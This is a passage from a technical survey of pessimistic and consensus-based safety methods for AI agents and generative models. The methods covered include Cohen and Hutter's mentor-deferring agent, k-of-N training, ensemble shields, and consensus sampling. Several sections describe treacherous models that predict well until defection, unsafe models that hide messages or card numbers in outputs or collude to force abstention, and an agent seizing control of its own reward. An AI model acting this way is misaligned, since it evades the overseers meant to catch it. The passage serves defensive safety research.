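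Left to itself, this agent would go round for ever, because it would never find out how thick the ice is. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a second set of beliefs about what the mentor would do, based on the mentor's past actions. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and computes X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It lets the mentor act if

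X > Y + Z,

where Y is the best worst-case value the agent can find and Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever Y is zero.

With β at 0.95, Y is 0.50 in the pond example. If the agent draws thick ice and a mentor who crosses, X is 0.90, so it defers if Z is below 0.40, which has a 20% chance. If it thinks the mentor is equally likely to cross or go round, its overall chance of deferring is about 10% per step. If the mentor takes the risk of crossing and the ice holds, the thin-ice model loses its weight. Crossing is better under both remaining models, so the agent will cross from then on.

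### What the agent's theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter proved three main results. With probability 1, any amount by which the value of π_β falls short of the mentor's shrinks to zero, so the agent does at least as well as its mentor in the limit. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also tends to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause something that has never happened before.

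For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E before it has a precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The constant c_E comes from an altered copy of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. It is the copy's prior weight divided by w.

The proof depends on this copy. Until E happens, the copy and the true model predict the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. If it stays above that level and β is close enough to 1, the copy stays in M_β, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

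A designer does not have to define E or even think of it. The agent needs only a set of world-models rich enough to include the altered copy, which requires an upper limit on how hard E is to compute. Cohen's plain-language post of the same title (michaelcohen, 2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." By contrast, the method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) requires someone to specify harm as a yes-or-no event, and derives cautious bounds on its probability from beliefs about competing theories.

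Keeping the risk low requires a β very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent assigns more probability to the truth when it starts acting. If that raises w to 0.5, β must still be at least 0.999995.

The theorem also covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that leads to E much later counts as a separate event, but that event may be harder to compute and so fall outside the agent's set of models. The guarantee for E ends once E has happened, even if the mentor caused it. And because the agent cannot distinguish bad new events from good ones, it avoids both.

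All three results assume that the true world-model is among the agent's models. The two results about the mentor also assume that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and that actual rewards always stay above a fixed positive number. Neither of these two results sets a deadline. Cohen and Hutter explain that a limit on lost reward is impossible in general environments because some mistakes cannot be undone. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) presents a later design that limits how often the agent needs its mentor. On average, in the first T steps, the mentor takes at most a constant times T^(2/3) log T exploratory steps, and the agent defers for safety only a constant number of times. Ignoring the logarithm, the limit on exploratory steps is about 4.6 times as high for a run ten times as long.

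Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. michaelcohen describes an agent with two theories about what determines its reward: how satisfied its operators are, or which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Suppose the agent gives the keyboard theory a weight of 80%, and seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under that theory and 0 under the other. Honest work is worth 0.7 under both. Seizing the keyboard has the higher average, 0.8, but its worst case is 0, so an agent with β at 0.8 or more works honestly. This would require a much lower β than the theorem does, but the argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim that it settles the matter.

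An agent can do as well as its mentor without copying it. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. They expect larger gains in complex environments, because people often miss patterns that a careful observer could be 99% confident about, but they have not proved this.

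In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah doubted that one method could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. With a very high β, the agent might defer all the time. The second theorem implies that deferrals eventually become rare for any fixed β, but that could take longer than anyone would wait. The agent is also impossible to build as defined, because it would have to update and plan with an enormous set of models. As an approximation, michaelcohen suggests an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the plan does badly.

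### Training against the worst of several reward functions

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) replaced the full set of world-models with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network, trained from a different random start, predicts the reward for every action. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations and differ on new ones. The agent receives no feedback in the new situations and must choose a policy from these predictions alone.

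Their training method, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, repeats the same steps many times:

1. Draw N reward functions from the ensemble.
2. Work out how well the current policy would do under each, and average the k functions under which it does worst.
3. Make the actions that would have done better under this average more likely.

If k equals N, the policy maximises average reward. If k is 1 and N is large, it maximises reward in nearly the worst case. In between, it roughly maximises its average reward over the worst k/N of the reward functions. Suppose that, for an unfamiliar image, 12 of 20 networks predict a reward of 0.9 for answering "seven" and the other eight predict 0, while all 20 predict 0.25 for asking for help. Answering "seven" scores 0.54 with k at 20 and 0.42 with k at 15, so it is better than asking for help in both cases. With k at 10 it scores only 0.18, so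 asking for help is better.

The main experiment used a similar choice. The networks learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, the agent could name one of the ten digits, earning 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, or take an eleventh action that always earned 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this action asking for help, though it was identified to the agent only by a number. They then showed the agent pictures of clothes and letters. A typical single network asked for help with clothes less than 2% of the time, because it usually predicted a higher reward for at least one of the digits.

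When the agent trained against the single worst of 20 reward functions for each image separately, it asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. The letters it tried to classify were mostly ones that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". When it trained on all the new images together, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters. The worst reward function is then the one with the lowest average reward over thousands of images, and a function that gives low rewards for boots may give high rewards for shirts.

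Caution cost little accuracy on familiar digits, as the results for image-by-image training show.

| k of N | Correct digits | Help requested on digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 96.9% | 2.8% |
| 1 of 10 | 98.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 99.4% | 0.02% |

These numbers also depend on the reward for asking for help. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues doubled it to 0.5, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help with almost all the new images but also with 7.6% of the digits, and its accuracy fell to 92.4%. At a reward of 0.1, the agent never asked for help with digits and asked less often with new images.

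Other tasks made the cautious action harder to find. In one, the agent could not ask for help and had to choose a digit. Choosing digit *a* earned *a* + 1 if correct and lost (*a* + 2)/9 if wrong, so a wrong "zero" lost 0.22 and a wrong "nine" lost 1.22. On pictures of clothes, the more cautious agents chose lower digits. In another task, a signal showed whether help was available. The cautious agents asked for help much more than the others when it was available, and never when it was unavailable.

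They also built a small driving task with two lanes and a top speed of 3. The car earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each off-road space and lost twice its speed if it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only off the road. When they later appeared on the road, agents trained on the average reward still drove at full speed almost all the time, while those with a lower k drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks had generalised from collisions off the road to collisions on it, and the 20 networks that the agent drew often included at least one of these.

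The method depends on the ensemble's members agreeing on the value of a safe action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that when an action always gives the same reward, all the networks learn to predict that reward for any image, so a cautious agent moves towards that action. When they added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digit images, the networks' predictions for the value of help no longer agreed, and lowering k did not make the agent more cautious. With 10% of the images, the agent was cautious again, and its caution was more strongly linked to k than with the full set of images.

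Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that the best policy found during training approaches the best possible k-of-N policy as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee is weak for the 100 rounds they used. With 11 actions, rewards of at most 1 and 95% confidence, it allows a gap of 1.6, which is more than the maximum reward. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds. In practice, the policies' values levelled off quickly.

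The method also takes a lot of computation. Each image experiment needed 2,000 networks and about 50 hours of GPU time. The method stores a separate choice for every state, and it assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about reward. The paper's opening example, a snowy road, would break that assumption because snow changes how a car responds to its brakes.

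### Taking the highest of several cost estimates

Practical systems use far fewer networks and do not search for the worst case over whole policies. They lose the main source of protection in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which is that for each new event, the set of models includes one in which that event is disastrous. Five trained networks may all fail to predict the same danger, and then using the worst of their estimates does not guard against it.

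Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate the future cost of an action. They used the ensemble as a shield to restrain an agent that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its earlier attempts, without changing its network. At each step, the shield compares the critics' highest estimate with the remaining budget, which is the cost limit κ minus the cost so far. If the estimate exceeds the budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x). For example, if the remaining budget is 3 and the critics estimate 2, 2.5 and 5, the excess is 2 and the action keeps about 14% of its weight. With the average estimate, about 3.17, it would have kept about 85%.

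They compared the shielded agent with SCARED, the same kind of agent without a shield, on five simulated tasks with many different cost limits.

| Task | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an unseen goal in a grid | +54% | −44% |
| Steering a simple robot to an unseen goal | +36% | −2% |
| Steering a car to an unseen goal | +10% | −1% |
| Running at a set speed, four-legged robot | +31% | −74% |
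| Running at a set speed, two-legged robot | −39% | −81% |

The shield raised return on four of the five tasks, perhaps because SCARED did not use all of its budget. In the grid, with a limit near 1, the shielded agent's return over all attempts exceeded 40, while SCARED's stayed below 10. The shield did not raise return on the two-legged robot, whose learned model made the largest prediction errors of the five. Kwon and colleagues think these errors made the critics too pessimistic.

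In the two steering tasks, the shielded agents were less safe than SCARED at first and became safer only from the second or third attempt. That would be a serious fault if one early accident could do lasting harm. The shielded agents also exceeded the limit when it was close to zero. Kwon and colleagues proved that the safety margin can shrink from one step to the next by at most the critics' error plus an allowance for the model's prediction error, but the shield can still choose an action predicted to break the limit. Their comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from taking the highest estimate rather than from checking the budget at all.

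### A penalty proportional to disagreement

A designer can also use the ensemble only in training, leaving a single network to run afterwards. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained five cost critics, each ignoring a random fifth of the examples at every update. They increased the cost of every action the policy tried by a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the five estimates.

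They derived the size of the penalty from a formula that Louis Bachelier published in 1900 for pricing stock options. It treats the critics' estimates as a bell curve and calculates how far cost would be expected to exceed a high threshold. Because the threshold moves with the average estimate, the average cancels out, leaving

penalty = β h σ,

where σ is the standard deviation and β is a weight that the designer sets, unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's β. With the published settings, β is 0.15 and h is about 0.0145, so the penalty is roughly 0.002σ. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a direct penalty on σ of the same size would have an identical effect.

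BCPPO and six other methods were each trained five times on each of five tasks, for 175 runs in all. The costs were artificial, consisting of a small penalty for large movements and an occasional spike when the agent's observations became extreme. The table gives the return and the highest average cost per step in 20 test episodes, averaged over the five runs. PPO-Lagrangian limits only average cost, while CPPO gives extra weight to the episodes with the highest costs.

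| Task | BCPPO: return / highest cost | CPPO: return / highest cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 17.4 / 0.17 | 17.1 / 0.05 | 18.8 / 2.01 |
| Pressing buttons | 15.3 / 0.25 | 14.2 / 0.28 | 14.8 / 1.35 |
| Pushing a box | 0.72 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 1.33 |
| Hopping | 773 / 0.013 | 607 / 0.009 | 3,498 / 0.099 |
| Four-legged running | 1,287 / 0.16 | 910 / 0.07 | 3,943 / 0.54 |

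No other method had both a higher return and a lower highest cost than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest result, since a method can achieve it by doing well on just one measure. BCPPO was better on one measure and worse on the other in 17 of the 30 comparisons, and its return on the hopping task was 78% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. The 95% intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three comparisons.

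The disagreement penalty may also have contributed little to the results. It has an effect only when λ, the penalty weight on cost, is above zero, which was true in just 0.1% of the logged updates on the four-legged robot. In shorter runs without the penalty, the highest cost rose when the robot pushed a box, but return fell when it pressed buttons. Hou and colleagues found better evidence for the mechanism itself. When they compared single updates with and without the penalty, the penalty tended to make actions with more disagreement less likely, although the rank correlation was only −0.12. Disagreement also rose in regions they had deliberately removed from the training data, but this does not show whether it rises wherever an agent lacks knowledge.

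### Penalising a language model's unfamiliar answers

Language models face a similar problem when a program generates N answers to a question and picks the one with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. More answers mean more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowered the score of unfamiliar answers by choosing the answer with the highest

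score − λ × prediction error.

The error comes from a small extra network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers and tends to predict them badly on unusual ones. Unlike an ensemble, this method needs only one extra network, and it does not need labels showing which answers are correct. Researchers had previously used such errors in the opposite way, as a bonus to encourage exploration.

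Yu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They trained the extra network on answers to school maths problems (GSM8K) and also used it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning questions (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at 512 answers.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
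|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and the combination did best. On the other two sets, the program did better by choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model. A reward model can be so unreliable on new kinds of questions that lowering its scores is not enough.

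The penalty's weight, λ, needed little tuning on GSM8K. With the two scores on the same scale, λ = 0 uses only the reward model and λ = 1 uses only the penalty. Accuracy at 512 answers was 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The choice of features mattered more. When the extra network was trained to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 answers never rose above 74.9%. A larger extra network predicted the features more accurately but led to worse choices of answers, because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

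A familiar answer can still be wrong. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 contained an arithmetic mistake and ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. The penalty may have responded to the format as much as to the arithmetic, and if a model usually made the same mistake, its wrong answers would be familiar to it.

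## Acting only where several models agree

Acting for the worst case requires an estimate of how good or bad each action would be. Another approach, which needs no such estimate, is to treat an action as safe enough only if several independent models would have taken it, and to abstain otherwise. These methods combine the outputs of trained models and are not themselves reinforcement learning. A designer could still apply them to policies trained with reinforcement learning, as long as the designer can get the probability that each policy gives to any action.

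### An imitator that gives each action its lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the idea to an agent that learns to act like a particular person, the demonstrator. Earlier theory assumed that the world can restart after a mistake such as a car crash, but this imitator gets a single run. One example in the paper is a sales representative who emails clients, because a relationship with a client can't be restarted.

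The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. A model gives a probability for every action, based on everything that has happened so far. Each step then works as follows:

1. Rank the models by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
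3. Draw an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover probability goes to asking the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has three models of a driver who comes up behind a cyclist.

| Model | Weight | Wait | Overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% |

With α at 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models. It waits 10% of the time, overtakes 20% of the time, and asks the driver the other 70%. With α at 0.2, it drops model C and asks only 10% of the time. Only the demonstrator's own choices change the weights, so the imitator learns only when it asks. The pessimistic Bayesian agent uses a similar rule, but takes the lowest value instead of the lowest probability.

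As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action itself, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Asking for help with probability θ raises the overall probability of an action to at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. This factor compounds, so with θ at 1%, a sequence of 100 actions could be up to 2.7 times as likely as if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

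Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among those kept for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also proved that the probability of asking tends to zero. Added up over all time, the cubes of that probability have an expected total of at most

|A|(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since α has to be smaller than w, this limit grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. A true model that starts with a tenth of the weight loosens it about ten thousand times.

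In their final theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound is very weak. With two actions, a w of 0.5, an α of 0.01 and 100 steps, it limits the risk only for events that would have a probability below about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ with the demonstrator in charge. They think better bounds may exist.

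In a toy example, the imitator did far better than its theorems guarantee. The demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of them. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits requests for help to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could have asked every time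 without exceeding the limit.

The example also shows how much the imitator holds back. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models it kept assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one choice. The most probable model assigned 22%, but the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

### Objections to the imitator

Cohen presented the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained model does not pursue a goal of its own. A program that predicts a person very well might do so by planning. It could then predict correctly for a long time and give a false prediction when that would serve its goal. The imitator takes an action only if every model it keeps supports it, so one accurate model among them is enough to block such a treacherous model.

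In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski accepted this argument but pointed out that a treacherous model can still control when the system asks for help by withholding its support. For example, a car swerving to avoid a crash might ask its passenger to take over. More subtly, the timing of a request might influence people in a way that eventually leads to disaster. Demski considered this the decisive objection.

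Cohen replied that the imitator copies what the demonstrator would do if called on at that moment. If a passenger who suddenly got the wheel would crash, the accurate models predict a crash, and the car crashes whether or not the imitator asks for help. A designer should therefore warn the person a few seconds in advance and have the imitator learn from what an alert driver does. Cohen added that a model can send very little information through these requests. A model that gives no probability to the action the demonstrator then takes is permanently excluded, and the timing of a single request in a run of a million steps carries about 20 bits. Demski answered that we should expect a sufficiently intelligent adversary to exploit any channel it has. The theorem on unlikely events cannot resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever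 chose it, which excludes any harm caused by the asking itself.

Demski also objected to the number of models required. If one training run in 10,000 produces a safe model, a consensus needs around 10,000 runs to have a good chance of including one. Even that may be too few, because runs of the same training method are likely to be safe or unsafe together. Cohen replied that an ideal Bayesian learner has to compare all the models anyway to find the best, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra computation. But neural-network training adjusts only one network, so a consensus of N networks takes about N times as much computation to train and run. Cohen agreed that nobody yet knew how to apply the method to neural networks efficiently.

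Another difficulty is the number of questions the learner may have to ask. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a hypothetical case with 1,000 models, one of which is right, and 1,000 decisions. At one decision, the 999 wrong models all favor the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the other 999, which favor the right action. The learner sees a 999-to-1 split every time, so it always has to ask. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed but thought the case artificial, because at first each answer should eliminate a large share of the wrong models.

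Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that asks fewer questions, for the simplified case with two actions and models that make definite predictions. It assumes the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The learner acts if the models that predict one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks. The treacherous models have too little weight to change which action the learner takes, and the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.0001, that is a little over 100, compared with 10,000 for 1/δ.

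Christiano accepted this answer for people who act predictably, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected the ratio to be small, because a treacherous model has to work out the right prediction and also decide when to depart from it, which should take a longer program. Christiano replied that a program that works out the right prediction in the course of doing something else can be shorter than any program that only predicts. They did not resolve this disagreement, and the imitator's practicality depends on the answer.

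### Consensus sampling

The imitator's list must include an accurate model of a person. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) requires only that at least s of k trained models, such as language models from different developers, are safe, without knowing which. The rest may be faulty or even designed to do harm.

The main concern is harm that no inspection of the output could find. A model might hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, or plant a security hole in a program that works. A safe model would be extremely unlikely to produce that exact picture or program by chance, so comparing the probabilities that different models assign to it can reveal the danger.

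The algorithm takes a prompt and makes up to R attempts to answer it:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate a response y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k. Otherwise, try again.
4. Abstain if all R attempts fail.

The table works through four responses with three models, two of which are assumed safe.

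| Probabilities from the three models | Average of the lowest two | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.134 | 0.0075 |
| 0, 0.28, 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.193 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.75 |

The models broadly agree on the first response, and the algorithm usually returns it. Only one model is likely to produce the second, so the algorithm almost always rejects it. The third response is good, and the algorithm still has a good chance of returning it even though an unsafe model gives it zero probability. In the fourth case, two of the three models are unsafe, which breaks the assumption that two are safe. Both are likely to produce the same harmful response, and the algorithm usually returns it.

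The value of s determines how many models have to support a response. If s were 1, the algorithm would divide the lowest probability by the average. That would reduce the chance of accepting the fourth response to about 0.0004, but it would also let any one model block a response, so the third response would never be accepted. The imitator's minimum rule has the same strength and weakness.

### Why the risk stays limited

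The proof starts with one attempt. The algorithm proposes y with a probability equal to the average over all k models, because it picks the model at random. It then accepts y with the probability in step 3. The average over all k models cancels:

average of all k × (average of lowest s ÷ average of all k) = average of lowest s.

Now take any s of the models and call them S. The average probability they give to y cannot be less than the average of the s lowest probabilities. The chance of returning y in one attempt is therefore at most the average probability that the models in S give to it. Adding this up over every response in a set U of unsafe responses shows that the risk in one attempt is at most the average risk of the models in S. There are at most R attempts, so

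P(unsafe response) ≤ R × (1/s) Σ pᵢ(U),

where the sum runs over the models in S and pᵢ(U) is the probability that model i gives an unsafe response. This holds for every choice of S, including the s safest models. If those models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the combined risk is at most ten in a million, whatever the other models do.

The proof holds whatever U contains, so the designer does not have to define harm, and the bound applies to kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. The proof does require each model to report the probabilities it actually uses to generate responses. An unsafe model might not, so the operator needs to control how the models are run.

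The abstention rate follows from the same calculation. Let Z be the average of the s lowest probabilities, added up over all possible responses. This is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ.

If most of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s, whatever an adversary does. The overlap is the lowest probability that any safe model gives each response, summed over all responses. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same response. For two safe models out of three with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the abstention rate is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit is 35% for 10 attempts and 1% for 44, but 44 attempts also allow 44 times the risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule can improve either the abstention rate or the limit on risk without worsening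 the other.

The algorithm also limits how much information an unsafe model can slip into a response. It behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R responses and someone who knew the unsafe models' secrets had picked one of those responses or abstained. That choice has R + 1 options, so it carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 2.3 bits when R is 4.

### Tests on bit strings and images

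The 2026 revision of the paper reports two small experiments, each with two safe sources and one unsafe source. In the first, the sources produced strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose each bit by a fair coin toss, and the other made each bit a 1 with 52% probability. The unsafe source also tossed fair coins, but set 1 to 16 bits at secret positions to spell a message.

Even the fair source produces a given one-bit message half the time, so consensus sampling has no basis for blocking it. A fair source produces a given 16-bit message only once in 65,536 strings, and with five attempts the bound on the risk is about one in 10,000. In 20,000 trials per setting, the algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly and abstained less when allowed more attempts, as the theory predicts. However, the safe sources were very similar, with an overlap of about 0.87.

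The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image-generating model. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", the unsafe source hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its picture. The pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Abstention | Pictures with a hidden number |
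|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. The test was also easy. Both safe sources were the same Janus model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source was easy to recognise because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and everything else zero. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% in these conditions, and the results are close enough to confirm that the algorithm works as designed. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and do not claim that the algorithm would stop a determined attacker.

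### When safe models differ or share a fault

Two safe models may hardly ever write the same text, even if they differ only in harmless points of style. Suppose one model uses a particular punctuation style 60% of the time and the other uses it 40% of the time. Their overlap for a single choice is 0.8. If a text involves 100 such independent choices, the overlap falls to about 0.04. With two safe models out of three, the guaranteed chance of success is then only 2% per attempt.

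Kalai and colleagues borrowed their approach from a method that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak devised to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. In experiments with that method, even models trained in the same way had little overlap. Real models may overlap somewhat more than those in the punctuation example, because a good model tends to keep to the style it starts with, so the differences do not all multiply.

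This approach works better for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, because safe models will often give the same one. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model that is too weak to hide a message do the writing, while larger models each give it short hints or check its finished answer. They have not tested this. A designer could also multiply every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. The system would abstain far less often, but the bound on risk would rise by the same factor, so an L of 3 would allow eight times the risk and leak three more bits.

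*Anchored Decoding* (2026), another method for reducing copyright risk, starts from a model that the designer knows is safe because it was trained only on permissively licensed text. It limits how far the distribution of whole texts may diverge from that model's, similar to the cap that Prinster and colleagues place on a task policy. This method lacks the main advantage of consensus sampling, which is that nobody has to know which model is safe.

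A fault that most of the models share is more serious than low overlap, because the algorithm then returns the harmful response instead of abstaining. If all three models recommend the same insecure code 5% of the time, the bound for four attempts is 20%. The proof doesn't assume that the models fail independently, but without some independence there is little reason to believe that s of them are safe. Using models from different developers makes shared faults less likely, but it usually also reduces the overlap, so the algorithm abstains more often.

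The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. A limit of four in a million per response adds up to about 0.4% over 1,000 responses. At 2.3 bits per response, an unsafe model could in principle leak a whole 20-digit card number in about 29 responses. Risks build up in the same way for an agent that acts many times, and each of its actions also changes the situations it meets later. Cohen and colleagues' theorem was meant to cover this case, but its numerical guarantees are very weak. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents as an open question.

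### Answering instead of abstaining

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, changed the algorithm so that it always gives an answer. Reliable Consensus Sampling makes the same R attempts with the same acceptance rule, but records every response it rejects. If all the attempts fail, it takes the rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the response with the largest total.

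The final step uses the highest probabilities because unsafe models can collude by giving almost no probability to good responses. This lowers the average of the s lowest probabilities and causes consensus sampling to abstain. The final step ignores these low probabilities, so unsafe models can no longer cause abstention this way.

However, an unsafe model can assign an arbitrarily high probability to a harmful response. Suppose that two of three models are assumed safe and the algorithm has rejected two responses, one harmful and one harmless. The models give the harmful response probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.4, and the harmless one 0, 0.02 and 0.03. The final step compares the highest probability for each, 0.4 and 0.03, and returns the harmful response, whereas consensus sampling would have abstained.

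The bound on risk reflects this weakness. It becomes

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z is fixed, but a larger R also increases the first term. When models overlap little, which is when people most want to avoid abstention, the second term is large. If consensus sampling would abstain 70% of the time and ρ is 10%, the final step adds 7 percentage points of risk.

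Their experiments were simulations, repeated 8,000 times. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three Qwen models given harmful requests, and altered those probabilities to create the unsafe models. They counted how often the final response came from a safe model. The table's figures for unsafe models are 100% minus the percentages for safe responses and abstentions.

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model / abstained / unsafe model | Reliable Consensus Sampling: safe model / unsafe model |
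|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the models unsafe | 20.4% / 71.8% / 7.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 15.8% / 72.5% / 11.7% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% / 83.0% / 15.6% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the large rise in responses from safe models, but the number from unsafe models also rose, and roughly doubled in the first and third settings. Safe models' share of the responses that users would have received was higher under the new method, especially when the unsafe models colluded. Neither the counts nor the shares measure how many responses were harmful, because an unsafe model can write a harmless response, which a consensus method is right to accept.

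In another version, when someone later finds that a response was unsafe, the algorithm identifies the model that gave that response the highest probability and excludes that model for similar prompts. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. This could help with harm that people can recognise afterwards, but not with a hidden message that nobody finds.

Whether a system should be made to answer rather than abstain depends on what happens when it abstains. For a chatbot that would otherwise return nothing three times out of four, the extra risk of answering may be worth taking. If a person or a trusted fallback policy can handle the unanswered cases, forcing an answer gives up most of the protection for little benefit.

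## Handing over when the ensemble disagrees

An ensemble can be used to judge whether the agent has learned enough to act, even if it doesn't choose the action. One policy, or the average of the members, proposes an action, and if the members disagree too much, a person or a fallback policy takes over. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes handing control to a person as the response that preserves the least autonomy but is the most reliable when a robot should no longer act unsupervised.

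### Choosing a threshold

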